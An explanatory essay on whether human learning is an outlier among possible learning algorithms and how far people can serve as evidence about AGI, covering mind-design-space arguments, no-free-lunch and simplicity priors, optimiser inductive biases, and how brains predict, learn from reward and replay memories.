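# Is human learning an outlier among general learning algorithms, and can people tell us what AGI will be like?

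## What does it mean to call human learning an outlier?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and perform nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Humans are an obvious source of evidence about AGI because they already learn and perform those tasks. Some have long argued that humans are nonetheless a poor source, because human learning occupies a tiny and unusual part of the space of possible learning algorithms and AGI will almost certainly come from a different part.

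If human learning is an outlier among general learning algorithms, then how children come to care about others, or how much practice a skill takes, has little bearing on what an AGI will want or how fast it will learn. If it isn't, alignment researchers have several billion people to study as examples. In the technical sense, an outlier is a member of a set that is improbable under a stated probability measure on that set, but people who call human learning an outlier seldom state the set or the measure.

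### Terms

A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a system's internal state in response to experience, as distinct from what the system ends up knowing. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London and DeepMind, describes installing DQN, DeepMind's program for learning Atari games, and watching it learn Space Invaders. For hours it moved the gunship around the bottom of the screen to no effect, but eventually it played very well. The same software learns other Atari games from scratch, many of them to human level or above.

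Discussions of "how people learn" tend to conflate four things that are easy to distinguish in DQN. Its learning algorithm relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that most reduces its error. Its reward function, which determines the outcomes it learns to repeat, comes from the game score. Its training data are the screens, moves and outcomes of its own play. The result of training is a particular player, which is a "mind" in a loose sense. Training the same algorithm on a different game produces a completely different player.

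A person's learning algorithm is whatever the brain does between birth and death to change itself in response to experience. Innate drives such as hunger and pain serve as the reward function, the person's experiences are the training data, and the adult mind is the result. Evolution shaped the algorithm and the drives through the genome, but each brain does its own learning. The claim that human *learning* is an outlier therefore concerns the algorithm alone. A very different algorithm could in principle produce a familiar mind if it learned from human-like data, and identical twins grow into different people even though they start with the same genome.

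A reference class is the group of cases we use to draw conclusions about a new case. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver looks at other nineteen-year-old drivers. The debate over human learning is largely about whether people and AGIs belong in the same reference class, and for which questions.

Whether humans can be an outlier among general learners also depends on what "general" means. Shanahan defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, and leaves open how wide. Yampolskiy counted humans among the minds with general intelligence in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), but argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans are not general intelligences and that researchers should stop treating AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. On that stricter definition, humans can't be an outlier among general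 learners because they aren't general learners. The outlier claim therefore needs the looser definition, on which AGI means roughly the human range of tasks.

### The argument, step by step

1. The space of effective learning algorithms is vast.
2. The human learning algorithm is unusual within that space.
3. AGI will come from elsewhere in the space.
4. So facts about people do not carry over to AGI.

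The argument depends mostly on step 3, which does not follow from steps 1 and 2. If engineers picked an algorithm at random from a vast space, the chance of landing near the human one would be negligible, but they start from methods that already work, on the computers they have, with whatever data they can get. Those pressures might push them towards algorithms like the human one or away from them, and the size of the space does not determine which.

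There is also a gap before step 4, because the step follows only for facts that depend on the learning algorithm. A chess player who calculates further ahead usually beats one who doesn't, and this should hold for any learner because it is a fact about chess. Other facts about people may come from their drives or upbringing, and an AGI with a foreign algorithm might or might not share the relevant ones. Even where the algorithm matters, its distance from the human one only removes a reason to expect similarity, without giving a reason to expect difference. The conclusion that we can't assume an AGI will be like a person is much weaker than the conclusion that it will be unlike a person, though the first is easily mistaken for the second.

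### From Sloman to Yudkowsky

The idea of a space of minds goes back at least to Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. As Yampolskiy summarises the paper, Sloman observed that "behaving systems" include more than one sort of mind, and he proposed to analyse them as virtual machines, which exist as software running on other machines. He thought the space had many discontinuities, and was neither a smooth continuum nor cleanly split into things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, and then work out how different virtual machines would explain the results. In later work Sloman paired the space of designs with a "niche space" of possible sets of requirements, and he expected many architectures to succeed in different niches.

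This research programme was concerned more with the structure of the space than with its size. The phrase has since spread well beyond it. Shanahan uses it to cover animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. An AISB (2026) synopsis for a talk on minds recommends this wide view to avoid both anthropomorphising AI and devaluing human thought as machine-like.

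In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, says that "What will artificial intelligences be like?" is a trick question because AIs don't form a natural class. Humans do, he argues, because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers so much that he compares it to a word for "everything that isn't a duck". He says two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, since people and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that evolution has conserved for some two billion years.

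He then maps possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than people but still recognisably people. Around that is a larger volume of posthuman minds, which transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere is minds-in-general. The sphere sits inside a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection and arguably AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

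He advises against generalising over the whole of mind design space, whether by claiming that all minds do something or that none do. Someone who predicts an AI's behaviour by imagining what they would do in its place will generally get a wrong, anthropomorphic answer. Forecasters should instead reason from what a mind is made of to what it will do. They can follow this advice and still use people as evidence, provided they can point to a mechanism that people and the machine share. The warning also applies to confident claims that AGI will *not* do some human thing, which is easy to miss because readers mostly meet the essay as an argument for how alien AI will be.

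The map is weak evidence. It has no axes or scale, and it doesn't define what makes two minds near or far. Yampolskiy quotes another version by Yudkowsky in which the circle around humanity holds all biological life, with no transhumans or posthumans, and it illustrates the point equally well. Readers noticed these problems early. In the discussion under *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, one asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind, another when he would give a reason to believe in the space at all, and a third where cats would go. Phil Goetz accepted that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase. He wrote that a shared building block does not make the finished things alike, any more than the word "the" makes *Hamlet* like a restaurant menu.

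### What the trillion bits establish

In the essay, Yudkowsky considers minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Each bit can take two values, so there are about $2^{10^{12}}$ possible specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky writes that any claim that all minds do X therefore has that many chances to be false, while any claim that at least one mind does X has that many chances to be true.

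This does show that universal claims about minds need proof. One counterexample is enough to disprove such a claim, and with so many candidates, nobody can rule one out by inspecting the few minds they know. Someone who says that every sufficiently intelligent being must be kind, or must get bored, can't prove it by pointing out that every intelligent being they have met is that way.

The number of possible minds does not establish that any particular claim about them is improbable. Each mind is a chance for the claim to be false only in the sense that it could be a counterexample, and there may be no counterexamples at all. One such claim is that no mind on the list can work out, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. If minds are programs, this claim also has $2^{10^{12}}$ chances to be false, but Turing proved in 1936 that it holds for all of them. Yudkowsky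 allows for this, since he claims variety only for logically consistent properties. But physics, limited memory and limited experience could also rule out every counterexample to a claim, and the count gives no information on whether they do.

The count is also of minds, but the argument needs a count of learning algorithms. Yampolskiy's two proofs that there are infinitely many minds unintentionally show how large the difference can be. In one, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the favourite number to N+1, and repeats this forever. In the other, he adds a delay of one nanosecond after each step of computation, then two nanoseconds, then three, and so on. The proofs work if a single unique fact or a slightly longer pause is enough to make a new mind, but neither produces a new way of learning. The trillion-bit count has the same problem. If a learning algorithm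 takes a billion bits to write down, 999 billion are left for memories and knowledge. That one algorithm then accounts for up to $2^{999{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of the minds counted, all of which learn in exactly the same way.

Lastly, we can list the possible learning algorithms without knowing how anyone chooses among them. *Counting Arguments and AI*, a blog post critical of this style of reasoning, gives the example of phone autocorrect. There are far too many possible corrections to check one by one at each key press, but autocorrect works because it doesn't search that way. Similarly, engineers looking for a learning algorithm will consider almost none of the possible ones.

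### Three readings of "outlier"

An outlier is something improbable under a given measure, so the meaning of the claim that human learning is an outlier depends on the measure. Writers use at least three measures and switch between them without saying so.

Human learning is an outlier among all possible algorithms, because most programs do nothing of interest and very few can learn to speak, cook and do algebra. By the same standard, gradient descent is an outlier, and so is whatever algorithm the first AGI will use. Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion human minds have ever existed and remarks that they are a small subset of an infinite landscape of possible minds. Engineers will also build only a finite number of AGIs, so these too will be a vanishing share of that landscape. But the fact that both are rare does not show how much they differ from each other. For example, two English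 novels may have the same plot, even though each is extremely improbable as a string of random letters.

The second reading, which the word "effective" in step 1 of the argument suggests, compares human learning only with algorithms that work. This reading is more interesting, but it needs a standard for what counts as working, one that specifies the tasks, the amount of experience and the hardware. Sloman's niches are relevant here because a design is good or bad relative to requirements. A mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every possibility, as Yampolskiy points out, but a mind in the physical world has to use shortcuts. Each added constraint rules out more algorithms. How many remain, and whether the human one is unusual among them, is an open empirical question.

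Even a firm answer to whether human learning is an outlier would not tell us what AGI will be like. If there were a hundred families of workable algorithms and people used one of them, human learning could be a one-in-a-hundred outlier and still be an excellent guide to AGI, because that family might be the only one engineers can find. Human learning could also be typical, with ninety of the hundred families resembling it, and yet be a poor guide because computer chips are better suited to one of the other ten.

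What a forecaster needs is the third reading, on which the comparison is with algorithms that engineers are likely to build. Let F be some fact observed in people, for instance that early attachments shape later values. The probability that F also holds of the first AGI is

$$P(F \text{ in AGI}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{engineers build } a) \times P(F \mid a)$$

where $a$ runs over learning algorithms and the last term is the chance that an AGI with algorithm $a$ would show F, given that people show it. The number of possible algorithms appears nowhere in this sum. An algorithm that nobody will build contributes zero to it, and so do $2^{10^{12}}$ of them. The first two readings matter only indirectly, as a fallback for someone who knows nothing about what engineers will do and so has to spread the first term thinly over everything possible, or everything workable. In 2008 that was a fairly reasonable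 state of mind. It is less so now that the leading companies all train large neural networks by gradient descent, though a forecaster may doubt that AGI will come from the same methods.

The last term of the sum matters as much as the first. An AGI's algorithm could be very different from the human one and F could still hold, if F comes from the data or the demands of the task. F could also fail for an AGI with a similar algorithm because its engineers chose a different reward function. So even on the third reading, "human learning is an outlier" describes only one input to the forecast, and each fact about people needs its own argument about where it comes from.

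The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction between two claims by Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who defends using people to draw conclusions about AI. Pope has granted, as "of course, true", that human learning is a tiny region in the space of all possible mind designs, and that this greatly limits what one can conclude about AI from people. Yet in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) calls the picture of humans in one corner of a giant sphere extremely misleading, arguing that the powerful minds anyone could build soon lie on a small manifold, a thin surface within the larger space. The two claims are compatible because the second is only about minds people could build soon, not all possible minds.

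### The main positions

Yudkowsky holds that humans are one small point in the space of possible minds, and that forecasts that start from the human case will generally be wrong. Pope thinks that how people's experiences and rewards produce their values is stronger evidence about AI than how evolution produced humans, which pessimists cite more often. Alex Turner, who has worked with Pope, expects value formation in the first AGI to resemble value formation within a human lifetime far more than anything in idealised models such as AIXI.

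Jacob Cannell, who replied to Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), goes furthest. He regards the brain as a universal learning machine built from fairly simple algorithms, and thinks a practical AGI could hardly be very different from it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes expects people to design the AGI's learning algorithm and use automated search mostly to tune its settings. Training the AGI would then correspond to learning in a single brain, not to the evolution of a species.

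## Is there a space of learning algorithms in which people could be an outlier?

Whether human learning is an outlier depends on the probability measure we use over learning algorithms. The measure could give every algorithm the same weight, give simple ones more weight, or include only those that work in our world or only those that evolution or engineers could find.

### Equal weights

Nobody can give all possible minds equal weight, though that sounds like the neutral choice. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs, so one could in principle list them one by one, but the list never ends. Probabilities have to add up to one, and equal probabilities on an endless list add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise.

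Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the list finite, but almost everything on it is noise. About half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are the full trillion bits long, and hardly any of those have a much shorter description. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound. If someone picks an $n$-bit string at random, the chance that a program of $n-k$ bits or fewer can output it is at most $2^{1-k}$. For $k=21$, a saving of less than three letters of text, the bound is about one in a million. Algorithms short enough to fit in a textbook, such as gradient descent, are therefore extremely rare on the list.

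### The no-free-lunch theorem

We could also weight all the problems a learner might face equally, but then all learners would do equally well on average. David Wolpert proved this in 1996, in one of the results computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled either 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner sees that A and B are both labeled 1 and must guess the label of C. Only two of the eight functions are still possible, 1-1-1 and 1-1-0. If all eight were equally likely at the start, C's label is now equally likely to be 0 or 1. A cleverer learner would do no better, because the labels of A and B carry no information about C's. Wolpert's theorem extends this to all binary classification problems. Every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all of those problems with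 equal weights.

Unequal weights change the result. Suppose the two constant functions (all 0s and all 1s) have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The chance that C is 1 is then

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

In this world, a learner that expects more of the same does well. But if constant functions are rare, with probability 1/16 each and 7/48 for each of the others, the chance falls to 3/10, and a learner that expects a change does better. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Whether a given bias helps depends on which problems come up.

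If all problems are weighted equally, no learning algorithm is more effective than random guessing. So the first step of the outlier argument, that the space of *effective* learning algorithms is vast, is meaningful only if some problems get more weight than others. Anyone who makes this claim presumably has in mind the distribution of problems our world produces.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that this distribution is heavily biased towards simple problems, and that neural networks share this bias. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data. To test whether real data is simple in this sense, they trained networks to label the rows of various tables and the pictures in two standard image collections, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. Most of the sets of labels compressed to well below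 the size random labels would need, so they can't have been drawn uniformly from all possible labellings.

In more surprising experiments on the networks themselves, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They fed these images to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special connection, but the networks still predicted new rows well, and a preference for simple solutions accounted for almost all of their success. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that need longer formulas. (The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 has a short formula, $(2+i)\times i$.) Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

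This is a good answer to anyone who cites no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general learners are impossible. It does less to settle whether people are an outlier. None of the experiments involved people, though a brain that learns from the same world presumably needs some similar bias. The requirement is also loose, since even an untrained GPT-2, which can do almost nothing, meets it. If every effective learner favours simplicity, that rules out nearly all the algorithms on a list that weights them all equally, but anywhere from a handful to thousands of very different ones might remain.

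### Weighting by simplicity

Simplicity can also supply the weights on the algorithms themselves. Imagine feeding coin flips into a computer that stops reading as soon as it has a complete program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program has about one chance in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This is the idea behind the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It gives a hypothesis $h$ the weight

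$$P(h) \propto 2^{-K(h)}$$

where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, in a version that counts only programs that mark their own end. Because the weights shrink so fast, their total stays finite even over an endless list, which solves the problem with equal weights.

Human learning could easily be typical on this measure. Pope thinks the most powerful and scalable learning processes are simple, and that powerful cognition mostly comes from applying them to complex data. If that is true of the brain, its learning algorithm has a short description and gets a large weight. Yampolskiy also proposed applying Kolmogorov complexity to minds, and thought minds with very short descriptions might be easier to discover.

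But the length of a description depends on the programming language. Goldblum and colleagues mention a vision model, close to the best of its time, that fits into 280 characters of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The code is so short because PyTorch already contains the parts, and a program that had to include them would be far longer. A language whose basic commands were neurons and synapses might need only 280 characters for the brain's learning algorithm, but a great deal of code to multiply two matrices.

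Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program, so an algorithm's complexity in one language exceeds its complexity in another by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters for a dataset of billions of bits, and mathematicians usually ignore it, but it can greatly change the weights of individual algorithms. Even an implausibly short translator of 100 bits can change an algorithm's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Choosing a language made for linear algebra can therefore make human learning look improbable, while choosing one made for neurons can make it look probable.

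Even in a fixed language, there is no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity. We can prove that an algorithm is simple by writing a short program for it, but we have no comparable way to prove that it is very complex, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. So a neuroscientist could one day show that human learning is simple in a given language, but the only evidence that it is irreducibly complicated would be repeated failures to simplify it.

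### Counting only what works, or what a search can find

If we count only the algorithms that work, an extreme outlier can become a typical case. Suppose one algorithm in a million resembles the human one, and a tenth of those work in our world, while only one in ten million of the others does. A random sample of a trillion algorithms would include about a million human-like ones, of which 100,000 work, and nearly a trillion others, of which about 100,000 work. Half of all working algorithms would then be human-like. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real success rates, and other numbers could put the human-like share close to zero.

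A learning algorithm that works still has to be found. Evolution could only find one that a genome could encode, that ran on the energy an animal can get from food, and that could be reached through ancestors able to survive. Engineers search under different constraints, so they might rarely find an algorithm like human learning, even if evolution usually would.

Some theory addresses how such circumstances shape the best way to learn. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) treat learning as finding a path down a partly visible landscape whose height is the learner's error, or loss. In their framework, gradient descent is the best rule for a learner that plans only a short way ahead. For one that plans further ahead, the best rule uses momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. If the learner has only partial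 control over its own parameters, the best rule may not follow the gradient at all. So two learners with the same objective can have different best rules because they differ in what they can observe and change, as brains and chips may well do.

Engineers can choose reliably among a very large number of candidates, because the data they need grow only with the logarithm of that number. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99% probability that its error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The search is limited more by which algorithms anyone thinks to include and how many they can train.

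### Pope's manifold argument

Pope objects to Yudkowsky's sphere because high-dimensional data almost always gather on manifolds with far fewer dimensions, rather than filling their space like a ball. A train moves through three-dimensional space, for example, but a single number, its distance along the track, is enough to locate it. Pope pictures such data as a sparse hairball, with thin strands separated by vast empty space, and expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to be distributed the same way. If so, the size of the whole space is a bad guide to how similar two such minds will be.

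Pope thinks the manifold of learning processes that can produce powerful minds is even smaller. The main evidence is that the brain and the leading AI systems both learn mostly by predicting their inputs, and use a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to direct what they have learned. Most of the researchers who built these systems wanted whatever worked on language and were not trying to copy the brain. Pope infers that few learning processes can produce powerful minds, and that evolution and engineering converged on similar ones.

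Pope also lists eleven alternatives, including networks that edit their own parameters, architectures bred by simulated evolution, and learning rules modelled on biological neurons. In 2023 Pope judged that most of them don't work very well, though the last entry, in which language models help rewrite their own training data, was an exception. This is relevant evidence about what engineers find when they try other methods. But gradient descent has had decades of tuning, and people have built hardware and software around it, so some of the methods that do worse may have been neglected rather than being bad algorithms.

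Pope cites *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which found that training in only 40 dimensions can match the performance of regular training. Pope describes this as training an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40, so that the possible "minds" lie on a manifold with 40 or fewer dimensions. Pope accepts that ordinary training is much less restrictive, because it adjusts all the parameters at once, but still expects the number of dimensions to be tiny compared with the full space.

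Li and colleagues first train a network and record how its parameters change. After training, they work out the main directions in which the parameters moved, then train again, moving only along those directions. Each of the 40 dimensions is a direction in the space of all the parameters, not one of the network's original parameters.

This result is impressive, but it is less surprising given that the 40 directions come from a full training run. Training traces a path through a space of millions of dimensions, but that path can lie close to a subspace with far fewer. The first run ended at a good solution, and the 40 directions summarise how it got there, so there ought to be a good solution somewhere near the space they span. Nobody could have picked the directions without doing the full training first, and nothing in the method makes two networks share the same 40.

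More importantly, this experiment holds fixed everything the outlier claim is about. The architecture and dataset are the same throughout, and the training is a form of error minimisation both times. The result shows that, under those conditions, networks can train well with little room to vary. It can't show that there are few learning algorithms. To test that, an experiment would have to vary the algorithm and check which versions produce capable systems.

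A small number of dimensions is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view that people could occupy a tiny part of the space of minds, as a reader pointed out in reply to Pope. Suppose that minds vary along 40 dimensions and people differ on only three of them. Even if each of the other 37 has just two settings, they allow $2^{37}$ combinations, or about 137 billion, and all people share one of them.

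Pope answered that training data shape the resulting mind more than architecture or training method does. That may be right, but it is an argument about data, not learning algorithms. The part of the manifold argument that remains is that two searches converged on prediction plus reward, and its strength depends on how closely brains and AI systems resemble each other in detail.

### Is all effective learning gradient descent?

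*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that a wide class of effective learning rules can be rewritten as natural gradient descent. This seems stronger than an observed convergence. If human learning and AGI's learning both have that form, one might think that neither can be an outlier relative to the other.

Shoji and colleagues count a learning rule as effective if the loss is lower at the end of some period than at the beginning, even if it rises temporarily in between. Plain gradient descent always steps in the steepest downhill direction, while many other rules go down at an angle to it. Natural gradient descent multiplies the steepest direction by a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix can stretch a vector and turn it, but always by less than 90 degrees, so the new direction still leads downhill. That was already known, and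 Shoji and colleagues prove the converse, that every downhill update can be produced by a matrix of this kind.

Suppose a system has two parameters. The steepest downhill direction is $(1,0)$, but the system actually moves by $(1,2)$, which is about 63 degrees off. The two are linked by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is symmetric. It is positive definite because multiplying it on both sides by any vector $(a,b)$ gives $a^2+4ab+5b^2=(a+2b)^2+b^2$, which is positive unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

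There is a general recipe for finding the matrix. Let $y$ be the steepest downhill direction and $g$ the actual update. The matrix that turns $g$ back into $y$ is

$$M=\frac{yy^\top}{y^\top g}+\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$$

where the vectors $u_i$ span all the directions at right angles to $g$. In the example there is one such vector, and choosing $(2,-1)$ gives the matrix with rows $(5,-2)$ and $(-2,1)$. Its inverse is the matrix in the equation above. The only condition is that $y^\top g$ is positive, meaning that the update goes downhill.

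The proof covers every effective rule that changes the parameters continuously. It also covers rules that take small enough steps, and the average update of rules with random noise. It is still a conjecture that every sequence of updates that improves performance has this form. Shoji and colleagues also tried the idea on feedback alignment, an alternative to the standard way of computing gradients. It is more plausible for brains because it sends errors back through fixed random connections. They trained a simple network this way to recognise handwritten digits and calculated the matrix that relates its updates to the standard ones.

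The theorem is correct but excludes very little, because the matrix is derived from the update after the fact and can change at every step. It also isn't unique, since any number above 4 could replace the 5 in the example. The matrix changes how we measure distance between parameter settings, and the steepest direction depends on that measurement. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare this to a mountaineer who climbs at right angles to the contour lines on a map. If the map has been sheared sideways, the mountaineer takes a different route and still believes it is the steepest.

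Surace and colleagues were worried about neuroscientists' proposals that the brain performs gradient descent on some cost. With $n$ parameters, specifying how to measure distance between parameter settings takes $n(n+1)/2$ separate functions, which is three for the toy example and about 450 trillion for a network with 30 million parameters. These functions can be chosen so freely that such a proposal is little help in predicting how the brain will change unless something else determines the distance measure. Likewise, in the outlier debate, saying that people learn by natural gradient descent mostly amounts to the undisputed claim that they get better at something.

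### Why the same form can generalise differently

Even two rules that visibly share the form can learn different things from the same data. Suppose a learner has to estimate the prices of an apple and a pear, starts with both at zero, and gets a single piece of data: one of each costs 10 together. The error is smallest along a whole line of solutions, since any two prices that add up to 10 fit perfectly. Plain gradient descent raises both prices equally and stops at 5 and 5. If we multiply each gradient by the matrix from the example, the prices rise in the ratio 3 to 7, because

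$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

and they stop at 3 and 7. Both learners have zero error on the data, but they disagree about the price of two apples, which is 10 for one and 6 for the other. The matrix has acted as an inductive bias.

Large networks have many more parameters than this and usually many solutions that fit, so the choice of update rule could matter there too. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that it does. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared three optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random batches of data, AdamW also rescales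 the change to each parameter separately, and Shampoo takes account of how parameters affect one another. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks best. They also encoded the images in fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from the same parameters.

Pascanu and colleagues used tiny networks and describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method. But other work finds similar effects. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the loss landscape's curvature to choose its steps. The quasi-Newton method could reach much lower loss on the training data, but its solutions generalised worse.

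Two learners can do equally well on new data and still have learned different functions. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports this for financial time series, where the signal is weak and many functions predict about equally well. Networks trained with different optimisers had statistically indistinguishable test errors, but the choice of optimiser still determined which function the network learned. For predictions about AGI, this is more worrying than a difference in accuracy, because an AGI could match people on every test we give it and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

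Researchers disagree about how much the update rule matters in practice. Goldblum and colleagues think that the architecture, meaning how a network's parts are arranged, is the main reason good solutions are easy to reach, and that the optimiser adds a small gain at best. They cite networks that generalise well after training without gradients. This doesn't directly contradict Pascanu and colleagues, who care about properties such as forgetting as well as accuracy on familiar kinds of data. But if Goldblum and colleagues are right, a brain whose synapses follow a strange update rule could still generalise much as an artificial network does, provided the two have similar enough architectures and learn from similar enough data.

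## How do people learn, and how much of it do other animals share?

Pope's claim that evolution and engineers converged on prediction plus reward depends on how brains learn. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the main components. Brains predict their input, learn from reward, replay memories, and have innate drives that determine what counts as rewarding. Neuroscientists know much less about how a human brain works out which of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, to change after a mistake.

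Most of the detailed evidence comes from mice, rats and monkeys, because researchers can rarely put electrodes in a person's brain. Accounts of human learning therefore rely heavily on the assumption that human neurons work like those of other mammals. This is probably right, but because textbook accounts of people already assume it, their similarity to accounts of mice is not independent evidence that people are typical.

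### Prediction

If someone hears the same tone many times and then a different one, the new tone produces a larger electrical response in their brain. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) cites such mismatch responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds. In mammals, many of the neurons involved seem to be in the upper layers of the cortex (the brain's outer sheet), in areas for vision, hearing and movement.

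Predictive coding is a popular theory of how the brain learns. In this theory, each area of cortex predicts the activity of the area that feeds it, and receives mainly the errors in that prediction. The brain can then learn without a teacher by comparing its predictions with what happens next. For example, a child who watches a ball roll behind a sofa can learn from whether it comes out the other side.

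Mismatch responses alone are fairly weak evidence for this. Neurons that have just responded to the same tone ten times may be fatigued, so a new tone could get a larger response simply because it activates neurons that aren't. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, but even a real error signal might only direct attention, without training any synapses.

### Reward and innate drives

An animal also has to learn what to do. In the 1980s two computer scientists, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, developed temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward it can expect from each situation $s$. After each step it calculates a prediction error

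$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it has just received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. It then adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. It can't predict when the light will come, so let the value of waiting be zero, and take $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$. On the first trial the light has no value yet and the juice is unexpected, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. The light's value then rises to 1/2. On the second trial the error is 1/2 at the light and 1/2 at the juice, and after many trials it is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

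In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in monkeys' brains, from neurons that release dopamine. The neurons first fired at the juice and later at the light. When Schultz withheld juice that the monkey expected, the neurons' firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. DQN, the Atari program, learns from a closely related formula.

This is the best match anyone has found between a brain signal and a machine learning algorithm, but it is less of a coincidence than it seems, because Sutton and Barto were building on psychologists' theories of how animals learn associations. The match shows that those theories got something right about animals. It is weaker evidence that engineers who ignored the brain would have arrived at the same algorithm.

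The formula takes the reward $r_t$ as given. In the brain, reward depends on innate drives, including social ones, which rely on circuits deep in the brain that the genome largely specifies. These drives also change with the state of the body. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. When the researchers then depleted the rats of salt, the rats went straight to the lever, before they had ever tasted the water in that state. A learner that only stored a value for the lever would have needed to taste the water again before changing its behavior. The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted and revalued it, so the simple formula can't fully explain their reward learning.

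### Replay

When a rat runs along a track, neurons in its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire in an order that follows the rat's position. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same neurons often fire in the same order, but many times faster. Rats became worse at learning mazes when experimenters interrupted the bursts of activity in which this happens.

A network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem that *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls catastrophic interference. Replay probably helps, because mixing in old experiences protects them. DQN does this too, by storing its past moves and training on random samples of them. But DeepMind described the technique as biologically inspired, so engineers didn't reach this similarity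 wholly independently either.

### Which synapses to change

Dopamine neurons send roughly the same signal to large groups of cells. This signal can indicate that a piano performance went badly, but not which synapses were at fault. Neuroscientists call the problem of identifying those synapses the credit assignment problem.

Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the final error. It starts from the output and sends errors back one layer at a time, multiplying them by the strengths of the connections they pass through. Gradient descent then uses the resulting gradient to adjust the connections.

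*The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists several reasons why real neurons would struggle to carry out backpropagation. Error signals would have to travel backwards through the synapses that carry information forwards, or through exact copies of them. Each neuron would have to communicate the slope of its response curve, and wait for the layers ahead to finish before it could adjust. The errors would also need a separate pathway that changes synapses without affecting what neurons are currently doing.

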